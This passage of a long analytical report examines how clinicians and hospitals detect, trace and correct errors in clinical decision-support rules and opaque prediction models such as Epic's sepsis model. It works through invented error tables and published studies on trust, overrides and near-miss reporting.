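A comparison would have to measure the inputs to the formula for final errors. In this invented example, a rule is wrong for 20% of patients. Because staff can read it, they catch half of its mistakes and reject only 5% of its right advice. An opaque model is wrong for 12% of patients, but staff catch only a fifth of its mistakes and reject 10% of its right advice. The last column changes only the share of the model's right advice that staff reject, from 10% to 4%.

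| Per 1,000 patients | Rule | Model | Model, less right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 40 | 88 | 35 |
| Final errors | 140 | 184 | 131 |

The rule does better than the model in the first comparison and worse in the second, and the only difference between the comparisons is how often staff reject good advice from the model. The rule and the model perform equally well when staff reject 5% of that advice. If staff kept rejecting 10%, they would have to catch 57% of the model's mistakes to match the rule's results, a larger share than they catch when using the rule.

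Staff who always followed the model's recommendations would make 120 errors, fewer than in any column of the table. Overrides reduce errors with the rule from 200 to 140, but increase errors with the model. Based on these numbers, a clinic with the model should discourage overrides, which challenges the view of the clinician as the safeguard.

This comparison holds only if the model is wrong 12% of the time in that clinic. In the last column, the model stops outperforming the rule once its error rate passes about 13%. If missing records and poor photographs raised that rate to 20%, staff would end with 192 errors. A rule can also become less accurate in a new place, but a nurse who fills in the answers herself will at least notice when she doesn't have one.

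The invented 10% rejection rate isn't especially pessimistic. In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians rejected 16% of the correct recommendations they saw and accepted half of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that was wrong for 12% of patients would leave about 201 errors per 1,000 patients. No matching experiment has tested a readable rule, so the rule's more favourable figures have less evidence to support them.

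### What nobody has measured in rural clinics

No study seems to have measured how often a rule and a model are each wrong about the same rural patients. Nor has anyone measured, for either one, how many of its mistakes rural staff catch and how much of its correct advice they reject. Researchers would need those six numbers for the calculation, along with how often staff still consult the aid after the first few months, since the Colorado doctors may not have looked at their score and the clinicians at Penda skipped the first language model in four visits out of ten.

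A trial could supply these numbers by giving some clinics a card and others a model, and recording what the clinician first thought, what the aid recommended, what the clinician did, and what the patient turned out to have. It would need about 1,100 patients in each group to detect the difference between 140 and 184 errors per 1,000, and more if the aids were assigned by clinic rather than by patient. Detecting the difference between 140 and 131 would take more than 20,000 patients in each group. A regional health service could easily run the smaller trial if it can find out what happened to the patients who were sent home.

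## Why are an opaque model's errors hard to trace and correct?

Any rule or model a clinic adopts will make some wrong recommendations, and somebody has to find out why and stop the error from recurring. With an opaque model, staff can check the input data and the output message, but they usually can't tell why the calculation between them went wrong. Even if they find the cause, they may have to wait for the vendor to fix it.

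An error is traceable if someone can find the input, rule or part of the model that caused it. It is correctable if someone at or close to the clinic can stop it from recurring. A doctor may trace an error to a wrong dose in a vendor's database but be unable to change it. A hospital can also correct an error without tracing it, for example by switching off a faulty alert.

### Tracing one missed warning

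In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman on a surgical ward develops sepsis overnight and no warning appears. Her heart rate is 104, and her blood lactate, which often rises in severe infection, is 4 mmol/L. The hospital's rule is supposed to warn staff when heart rate is above 90 and lactate is above 2.

The ward staff can check the input. A nurse may have written the heart rate on paper and typed it in the next morning, or the laboratory may have filed the lactate under another patient's name. Software can also fill a gap with a misleading value. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested a sepsis model, the system treated any missing entry for oxygen as "room air". A patient whose oxygen use nobody had recorded could then look healthier than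 she was.

Even if the values are right, the software may have misread them. Some laboratories report lactate in mg/dL, which gives a figure about nine times larger. Software that expected mg/dL would read the woman's lactate of 4 as very low. Code numbers for drugs and tests cause similar trouble. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in alerts that depended on how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body, so an alert meant for tablets might also appear for a skin cream. Ward staff don't see these lists, so the hospital's informatics team, which maintains the software, has to check them.

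Next, somebody reads the rule. Suppose its third condition excludes patients on the day of an operation, when a fast heart rate is common. The woman had surgery that morning, so the team has found the cause.

If the rule had been sound, investigators would have checked the alert threshold and the display. A colleague might have raised the lactate limit from 2 to 5 to reduce false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians near Beijing minimised Brilliant Doctor's window because it could cover the "Save" button in the patient's record. A clinician who had minimised the window could have missed a warning that the software had produced correctly.

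### Where the search stops

Now suppose the hospital uses a learned model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 and warns staff at 30. The woman scored 22, so staff got no warning. The team checks the input, the mapping, the threshold and the display, and finds nothing wrong. The score is the sum of the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, so the team has no rule to read.

| Where the fault might be | Who can check a rule | Who can check a learned model |
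|---|---|---|
| Input | Ward staff | Ward staff |
| Unit or code mapping | Informatics team | Informatics team |
| Rule or learned pattern | Anyone who can read the rule | Whoever has the model and its training data, often only the vendor |
| Alert threshold | Informatics team | Informatics team |
| Display | Ward staff and informatics team | Ward staff and informatics team |

The team can learn a little more if the vendor lets them run the model on altered data. They change one value at a time and find that the score rises to 41 when they delete the operation from the patient's record. So the operation lowered this patient's score, but that may not be a mistake. A fast heart rate is less alarming after surgery, and the model may be right to discount it in most patients. Or surgical patients in the training data may have developed sepsis less often because they received preventive antibiotics.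 To decide between these explanations, the team needs to know how doctors treated the patients in the training data. A list of influential factors from SHAP would not show which explanation is right.

Lowering the alert threshold to 20 would have produced a warning for this woman, but it would also produce warnings for many other patients and leave the learned pattern unchanged. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 flagged 82% of hospital visits with sepsis, but only 11% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

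Who can keep looking for the cause of an error depends on who trained the model. The vendor of the model that Dutta and colleagues tested chose the type of model, its inputs and the training settings. The hospital group matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient visits, so its team could look up how its surgical patients had been treated. A hospital that buys a finished model has to ask the vendor, as would a patient who wanted to prove a defect in court. A village clinic may also have no informatics team, so its staff might be able to check only the input and the screen.

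### The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data

In the mid-1990s, researchers found a dangerous pattern in a model before any patient was exposed to it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding.

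The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent them home without that treatment.

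The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective, since the networks had trained on the same kind of data. They could have corrected this error by leaving out patients with asthma, removing asthma from the inputs, or changing the recorded outcomes for those patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

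Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate kind of readable model:

$$g(p)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

Here $p$ is the patient's probability of dying, $g$ converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, and $\beta_0$ is the starting value. Each $f_j$ is a graph of how one finding, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{jk}$ shows the extra effect of a pair of findings. The model had 46 single findings and 10 pairs, so a person could look through all 56 graphs. It did slightly better than the opaque methods in the comparison, with an area under the curve of 0.857 against 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

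The asthma pattern appeared again as one graph. Setting that graph to zero removes asthma's contribution and leaves the other 55 graphs unchanged. A neural network has no single part to edit in this way, because its internal calculations mix asthma with the other findings. Even if the researchers removed asthma and retrained the network, it might still learn some of the pattern from wheezing, another input.

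The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive treatment. A later account of the work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list. It says the researchers believed that the 1990s network had learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody noticed because the readable rules didn't include them. If so, they were right to worry about undiscovered faults, although they inferred this from the newer model and didn't find the patterns in the network.

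Even when a model is readable, someone has to recognise its mistakes. Doctors know that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia, but they might not question a misleading graph for blood sodium. The data also can't supply the right value for asthma, because most of the patients with asthma had received intensive care. Setting the graph to zero would treat asthma as harmless, but Caruana and colleagues say that these patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. An expert would have to estimate the extra risk and draw it in by hand.

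### Readable rules that failed for years

Rules can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where the alerts followed rules that the staff had written. Two of the four went unnoticed for more than a year.

One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients wouldn't have been due a reminder for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. Wright discovered the fault by chance in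 February 2013 while demonstrating the software, and the hospital fixed it the next day. By then, about 9,800 of an expected 33,300 alerts had failed to appear.

Another alert, for lead tests in two-year-olds, failed for 850 days. The team found it by plotting how often each of the hospital's 201 alerts appeared and looking for odd shapes in the graphs. Establishing the cause was much harder because the official log showed no changes to the rule since 2006, and an automatic log in the software was itself faulty. The investigators had to restore backup tapes, which showed that someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without filling in any values. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. The team never learned why anyone had added them.

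Staff noticed excess alerts much sooner than missing ones, because they could see an unnecessary alert but had no sign that one was missing. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order a mammogram and a cervical smear, and users complained immediately.

The thyroid and lead failures are strong evidence that readable rules don't prevent unnoticed errors. Doctors see the alert but not the rule behind it, so they have no reason to read the rule when no alert appears. Once the amiodarone team was investigating, readability helped them see that the rule still contained the old code. But the investigators also had the source code and could interview the developers. Wright and colleagues warn that hospitals with commercial software may lack this access and need the vendor's help.

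The problem extends beyond one hospital. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident that their organisation could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across different organisations and record systems, including trouble with updated codes and software upgrades.

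A learned model is exposed to the same faults. If it used amiodarone as an input, the new code could also make the drug disappear from its calculation. The alert would still fire, but some patients' scores would be slightly wrong, which would be harder to spot than an alert that had stopped. A hospital could still detect a sudden change by plotting the scores over time, which doesn't require understanding the model.

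### A dose that a doctor checked at the pharmacy

Staff can sometimes trace an error by comparing the advice with another source. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a doctor prescribed one pill a day of the prostate drug tamsulosin, as the decision-support system Brilliant Doctor advised. Some older patients with severe symptoms started taking two without asking him and told him that it worked well. He then read the drug's description at the pharmacy, which allowed one or two pills a day, and found that the system's advice was incomplete.

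The clinician didn't need to know how the software ranked diagnoses, because the error was in a statement about a drug, which he could compare with the pharmacy's independent information. There is no such reference for a patient's probability of having sepsis. Even then, he checked the dose only because some patients had ignored his instructions. If they had all taken one pill and put up with their symptoms, he might never have suspected the software.

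The error was easy to trace, but the doctor who found it apparently couldn't correct the software. He could change his own prescriptions, but Wang and colleagues don't report that anyone fixed the system, and other doctors in the county's 18 clinics could have gone on reading the incomplete dose. The clinics kept the system disconnected from the internet for security, so a correction by the vendor wouldn't have reached them automatically.

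### Epic's sepsis model and its replacement

Hospitals can show that a model performs badly without knowing how it works. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found the area under the curve of 0.63 mentioned earlier. Epic's own information gave 0.76 to 0.83 (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

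Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as an error. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits, the number with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A hospital and a vendor could therefore disagree about whether the model had missed a particular patient.

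The first model was a form of logistic regression, so someone who had its weights could have examined them one by one. Its opacity came largely from secrecy. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the billing definition and the use of antibiotics as an input may have contributed to the model's poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so she learns little from a score that rises afterwards. Both explanations are plausible, but years of outside testing had not established either as a cause.

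Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study. Each hospital could adjust this version to its own patients, whereas the first had used a single set of weights for every hospital. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

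| Range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better in every health system, although at least 74% of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. It also needed a different threshold in each place. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The second version also can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

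Epic reduced the errors by replacing the whole model, without anyone tracing most of those errors. The new model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the old one. The change may be worthwhile for patients, but a doctor who wants to know why the new version missed her patient will find it no easier to learn the reason, and may find it harder.

The correction also spread slowly. Researchers at Michigan's hospital published the first version's failings in June 2021, but the hospital didn't switch to the second version until about November 2024. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Some may have had acceptable results with it, but each would have had to test it to find out. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests in which the first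 version's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### When an update moves the errors

A better model can still be wrong about patients whom the old one got right. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases, so the number of patients caught only by the new version equaled the number caught only by the old one. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, the new version could have missed anywhere from 0 to 40 whom the old one caught. The published averages don't show the actual number.

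A retrained model that misses patients the old one caught is especially dangerous if staff have learned when to rely on the old one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have kidney disease, which can raise troponin without a heart attack. A chest-pain model is wrong for 40% of these patients and 5% of those with healthy kidneys. Staff have noticed this, so they follow the model for patients with healthy kidneys and use their own judgement for those with kidney disease, where they are right 80% of the time. The vendor then retrains the model, and its error rate rises to 8% for patients with healthy kidneys and falls to 5% for those with kidney disease.

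| Final errors per 1,000 patients | Old model | New model, same habits | New model, after staff adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with healthy kidneys | 40 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 with kidney disease | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 104 | 74 |

In this invented example, the model's own errors fall from 120 to 74, but the final errors rise from 80 to 104 until staff change their habits. This is because staff keep following the model where it has become less accurate and overriding it where it has become more accurate. The studies of Epic's model didn't measure whether anything similar happened to staff after the switch.

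A hospital could reduce this risk by running both versions on the same patients and telling staff where the answers differ. Wong and colleagues had the data for this comparison because the first version kept calculating scores in the background after the switch. Mass General Brigham ran the second version silently for more than five months before deciding whether to use it. When a printed rule changes, staff can find the changed line by comparing the old card with the new one.

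### Oversight after launch

Models need continued checking once clinicians are using them, but hospitals may often neglect this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil doesn't say who wrote the review or which journal published it, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as oversight.

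Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. This overstates the finding, because a paper about building or launching a model may not mention a monthly oversight committee. The review would still be worrying if it is accurate, because a hospital without an oversight process depends on individual clinicians to notice errors and on someone else to act on their reports.

The investigation at Brigham and Women's Hospital gives firmer evidence of that gap. Wright and colleagues found that clinicians often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not. In their survey, 24 of the 29 information officers had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. User reports are a reasonable way to catch obvious errors, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, but they are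 much less likely to catch an alert that never appears or a risk score of 22 that should have been 41.

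## How does practice change when an error cannot be traced or corrected?

A hospital that can't find the cause of an error, or can't get the vendor to fix it, still has to decide how staff should handle the model. The options are to check every recommendation, ignore the model, use it only for some patients, add a local rule, work around it, switch it off, or carry on as before. Researchers have seen clinicians do several of these. But no study seems to have followed a hospital from an unexplained error through its response to the effect on patients, so the drawbacks of each option must largely be inferred.

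### What each response costs

The invented chest-pain model described earlier was wrong for 40% of patients with kidney disease, who were 200 of the 1,000 patients, and for 5% of the rest. Suppose the vendor leaves the fault in place, and doctors working alone are wrong about 20% of patients in each group. A full check, such as a second troponin test and a call to a cardiologist, would take ten minutes of staff time and catch three-quarters of the model's errors without adding new ones.

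| Response | Final errors per 1,000 | Extra staff time | Evidence that staff do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and follow every recommendation | 120 | None | Observed |
| Ignore the model | 200 | None | Observed |
| Switch it off | 200 | None | Inferred |
| Check every recommendation | 30 | 167 hours | Observed |
| Use it only for patients with healthy kidneys | 80 | None | Inferred |
| Add a local rule to check patients with kidney disease | 60 | 33 hours | Inferred |
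| Work around it | Unknown | Unknown | Nurses' own reports |

Checking everything leaves the fewest errors but takes 167 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and call this kind of effort "hidden work". Clinicians verify outputs, deal with false alarms, write down their reasons and explain the software to colleagues, and measures of speed often miss all of this. Checking can also become passive. If tired staff caught only a quarter of the errors, 90 would remain and the checking would still take 167 hours.

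Ignoring the model saves that time, but patients lose whatever the model got right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* measured part of this loss in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. When they changed their answers, 9% of the changes were from right to wrong even though the AI was right. These examiners weren't reacting to a known fault, so the study shows what is lost when examiners ignore good advice, but not how often an unexplained error leads them to ignore it.

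A hospital can restrict a model without knowing why it fails, as long as the hospital knows which patients the model fails for. If it guesses the wrong group, restricting the model can do more harm than continuing to use it. Suppose a hospital notices several errors in older patients and stops using the model for its 300 patients over 70, but age has nothing to do with the fault. If doctors make 60 errors in that group where the model would have made 36, total errors across all patients rise from 120 to 144.

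To add a local rule, staff must know which group of patients the model's errors affect. Caruana and colleagues could correct their readable pneumonia model by changing a single weight. With an opaque model, the nearest equivalent is to add an instruction such as "repeat the troponin test in kidney disease, whatever the score". Staff can read and change this rule, but it may stay in place after the vendor reduces the errors. If the next version were wrong for only 5% of patients with kidney disease, staff would still spend 33 hours on checks that caught seven or eight errors. Somebody should therefore retest the rule whenever the model changes.

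Staff can work around a system by changing what they enter, or when they enter it, to get the behaviour they want. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm. Of these nurses, 49% said they used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52% said they had changed the timing of their notes or the order of care to avoid negative flags. This is weak evidence because the article doesn't explain how the firm chose the nurses, and the questions covered hospital AI in general, including software that plans staffing. The answers also can't show how often nurses were working around a real error.

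Workarounds could still cause unnoticed harm. A nurse who waits for a patient's racing heart to settle before recording the rate avoids an alarm, but every model that uses the record then gets data that make the patient appear healthier. If developers later train a new version on those records, it may learn from data that leave out the high heart rates.

Switching the model off makes sense when staff do better without it. In this example, that happens only if more than 43% of patients have kidney disease, so a kidney clinic might switch it off but a general emergency department should not. Keeping it on leaves 120 errors in every thousand patients, fewer than switching it off, but 80 of those errors affect the 20% of patients who have kidney disease. Hospitals do keep using such models, as many did with Epic's first sepsis model.

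### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Staff may also carry on because they haven't noticed the fault. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas et al., 2026) tested whether physicians would detect a false AI classification from their own patients' recoveries. The participants, recruited online, said they worked as doctors. Each was given 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

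The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked in each group. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

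| | Drug works: "high" label | Drug works: "low" label | Useless drug: "high" label | Useless drug: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments. When the drug worked, their average rating for the "low" group was almost exactly right, but they had withheld the drug from 44% of those patients. At the average treatment rates, about five fewer patients would recover in that group of 30 than in the "high" group. When the drug was useless, physicians gave it to most of the "high" group and believed it helped both groups.

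Only in the first experiment did Vinas and colleagues ask physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians gave this rating once, after the last patient, so it can't show whether the recoveries had lowered anyone's trust. Those who rated the AI as more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more closely. Physicians' use of the drug is better evidence of how much they relied on the AI than their ratings are.

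It was reasonable to follow the labels at the start, since the physicians had no other information that distinguished one patient from another and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to it may have been a sensible habit, because doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. But they argue that the label should have had less influence on the effectiveness ratings, since by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. In real practice, a doctor would know far more about each patient, which could make the fault easier to notice or easier to attribute to something else.

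### Why outcomes can hide a fault

Following a false label can produce results that seem to confirm it. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 89% of the "high" group and 56% of the "low" group, so the expected recovery rates were

$$0.893\times0.7+0.107\times0.2\approx0.65 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.557\times0.7+0.443\times0.2\approx0.48.$$

A physician who compared the two groups would see about 65% recover in one and 48% in the other, as the labels predicted. The difference came entirely from her decisions about whom to treat. To discover the fault, she would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered under either label.

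A physician could also come to believe that the useless drug worked. In the "high" group, the average physician gave it to 23 or 24 patients, about 16 of whom would be expected to recover. She left only six or seven untreated, so she had little to compare those recoveries with. Physicians who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug as more effective, particularly in the "low" group. Vinas and colleagues call the mistaken belief that the drug works an illusion of causality.

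A sepsis model's false alarms could also go unnoticed. If a high score prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the model appears to have been right, whether the patient had sepsis and benefited from early treatment or never had it. Staff could distinguish these cases only by withholding antibiotics from some high-scoring patients, which would usually be unacceptable, or by reviewing other evidence of infection afterwards.

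Doctors in practice also see fewer outcomes than participants in the experiment did, and they see them later. Suppose a model's error rate for one kind of patient doubles from 10% to 20%, and a doctor sees 20 such patients a year. Even if she learns every outcome, she should expect only four errors instead of two. She would see four or more about 13% of the time at the old rate, and two or fewer about 21% of the time at the new one, so even after a year of careful attention she could easily be wrong about whether the rate had changed.

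### Trust after an error that people can see

Some studies seem to show the opposite problem, with people giving up on a model too readily. Strong and colleagues report that trust declined significantly after people saw an AI make errors, even when its performance stayed within expected bounds. They cite an intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues and a radiography study by Rainey and colleagues. The review doesn't pool the results, so it gives no estimate of the decline's usual size or duration.

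*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes a similar pattern in the researchers' earlier experiments, in which people made forecasts for money. Most participants chose an algorithm over their own forecasts when they knew nothing about its performance. They were much less willing to choose it after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecasts. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

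In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists' trust in pill-recognition software fell when it raised a false alarm by rejecting a correctly filled bottle. The study suggests that in a real pharmacy they would inspect such a bottle again, adding to their workload and fatigue. One participant didn't mind much, because they thought the software should err on the side of caution. Pharmacists who could see how uncertain the AI was also adjusted their trust more from one bottle to the next. Hospitals should want this, provided the adjustments go in the right direction.

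In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses' and physicians' trust did not clearly collapse after wrong recommendations. In one of the two series of cases, their trust rating fell from 5.4 to 3.6 out of 7 at the first wrong recommendation. They gave that rating before learning of the error, so they were probably reacting to something implausible in the advice or to a harder case. Ten of the next 16 recommendations were also wrong, and participants learned this after each answer. Over all 21 cases, trust declined in that series but showed no clear trend in the other. At case 17, after many errors, 53 of the 68 participants accepted a correct recommendation.

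People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review mostly about patients, reports that people tend to see human errors as part of learning and AI errors as signs of a flaw in the system. This view is reasonable when a model isn't corrected, because the model will probably repeat its mistake with a similar patient, while a colleague who misreads an ECG may do better next time. It makes sense to trust the model less for similar patients, but a doctor who can't tell what made it fail doesn't know which patients are similar, and she may come to trust it less for everyone.

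### Letting people adjust a model

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a model they knew was imperfect if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people, mostly young adults, to predict high-school students' rankings on a maths test. They offered participants a statistical model and told them its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Others, if they chose the model, could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or replace half of them.

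Only 32% of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust them slightly and 73% when they could replace half of them. Participants with these options also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model. Their adjustments were modest, averaging about five percentiles.

How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. In a third experiment, people used a model and then saw how they had performed. Those who had been free to adjust it were more satisfied, thought better of the model, and were more likely to choose it again.

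The participants were lay people forecasting test results, and nobody's health depended on their answers. The experiments also measured willingness to use a model that outperformed them. Letting doctors adjust the chest-pain model might persuade them to use it for patients with kidney disease, for whom its predictions are much worse than the doctors' own. A small adjustment wouldn't protect those patients. If the model puts a patient's risk at 3% and the true figure is 40%, moving it to 5% leaves him in almost as much danger, and the doctor may feel that she has dealt with the problem.

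A local rule gives staff a different kind of control, because it lets them completely overturn the recommendation for the patients it covers. It might affect acceptance the same way the adjustments did, but nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians.

### What could reconcile these findings

People who lost trust in a model could usually see a particular mistake. A forecaster could compare a prediction with the result, and a pharmacist could see that the rejected bottle held the right pills. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, no one could tell from a single patient that a label was wrong. If a patient with the "high" label took the drug and stayed ill, he could be one of the 30% for whom it failed. People could see the fault only by comparing groups of patients.

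This suggests that clinicians lose trust in a model when they can see an error in a single case, but keep trusting it when the error shows up only as a pattern across many cases. If so, trust would depend less on the number of errors than on how easy each is to recognise, and a hospital could abandon an accurate model after one shocking mistake while keeping another that disadvantages the same kind of patient for years without anyone noticing.

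Other explanations are possible. The forecasters could fall back on their own predictions, whereas the physicians had only the label to tell patients apart. The studies also measured different things, and a clinician can say she trusts a model less and still follow it, as the nurses' results suggest.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving physicians the same meaningless labels and showing half of them a running table of how many treated patients recovered under each label. Researchers would ask about trust before, during and after the 60 patients, and record which patients got the drug. If the table reduced both trust and the difference in treatment between labels, visibility would be a good explanation. If it reduced only trust, the physicians would be following advice they no longer believed. Letting half of each group change a few labels would also show whether a little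 control restores confidence in a worthless classification.

### Losing the skill to override

When doctors fall back on their own judgement, the outcome depends on how good that judgement still is, and using AI may weaken it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors detected precancerous growths less often afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the decline.

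Suppose that after several years of using the chest-pain model, doctors' accuracy without it falls from 80% to 70%. Restricting the model to patients with healthy kidneys would then leave 100 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 80, and switching it off would leave 300 instead of 200. If their accuracy fell to 60%, restricting the model would bring no benefit, because doctors would be no better than the model for the patients on whom it is least accurate. The hospital's other options could become less useful each year it waits for a correction.

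The doctors may not notice this decline until they have to work without the model's support. Strong and colleagues found that researchers had raised the loss of skill only occasionally and hadn't tested it systematically over time. They also describe an interview study in intensive care, which suggested that more automation could make clinicians less able to detect and respond to the system's errors. Clinicians would then be worse at overriding the model even while it was still running.

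Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. One safeguard is for doctors to handle a sample of cases without the model and compare their answers with a reference standard, but those patients may miss a correct warning from the model. Doctors could avoid most of this risk by giving their own answer first and seeing the model's answer before they act, although they would then be practising with help available.

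### Near misses that nobody reports

When a doctor overrides wrong advice before it harms the patient, which is called a near miss, the hospital learns of the model's mistake only if she reports it. If doctors don't report the mistakes they catch, colleagues on other wards may keep following the same wrong advice. A survey by Wright and colleagues showed that hospitals rely heavily on such reports to find malfunctions.

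In the Black Book survey, 33% of nurses said they were less willing to report a near miss, and only 38% felt safe overriding the AI. TechTarget links these answers to surveillance more than to unexplained errors. About 71% of the nurses said activities could be traced to individual nurses, and 51% said managers used AI data in performance reviews or coaching. A nurse in that position might reasonably worry that the record will show who dismissed an alert but not why the model produced it.

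Staff who say they are less willing to report problems may not actually report fewer, but a modest fall could matter. Suppose a fault causes ten near misses in a year, and the safety team will recognise a pattern only if it receives at least three reports. If staff have a 30% chance of reporting each near miss, the team has a 62% chance of receiving enough reports. If the chance of reporting falls by a third, to 20%, the team's chance roughly halves, to 32%.

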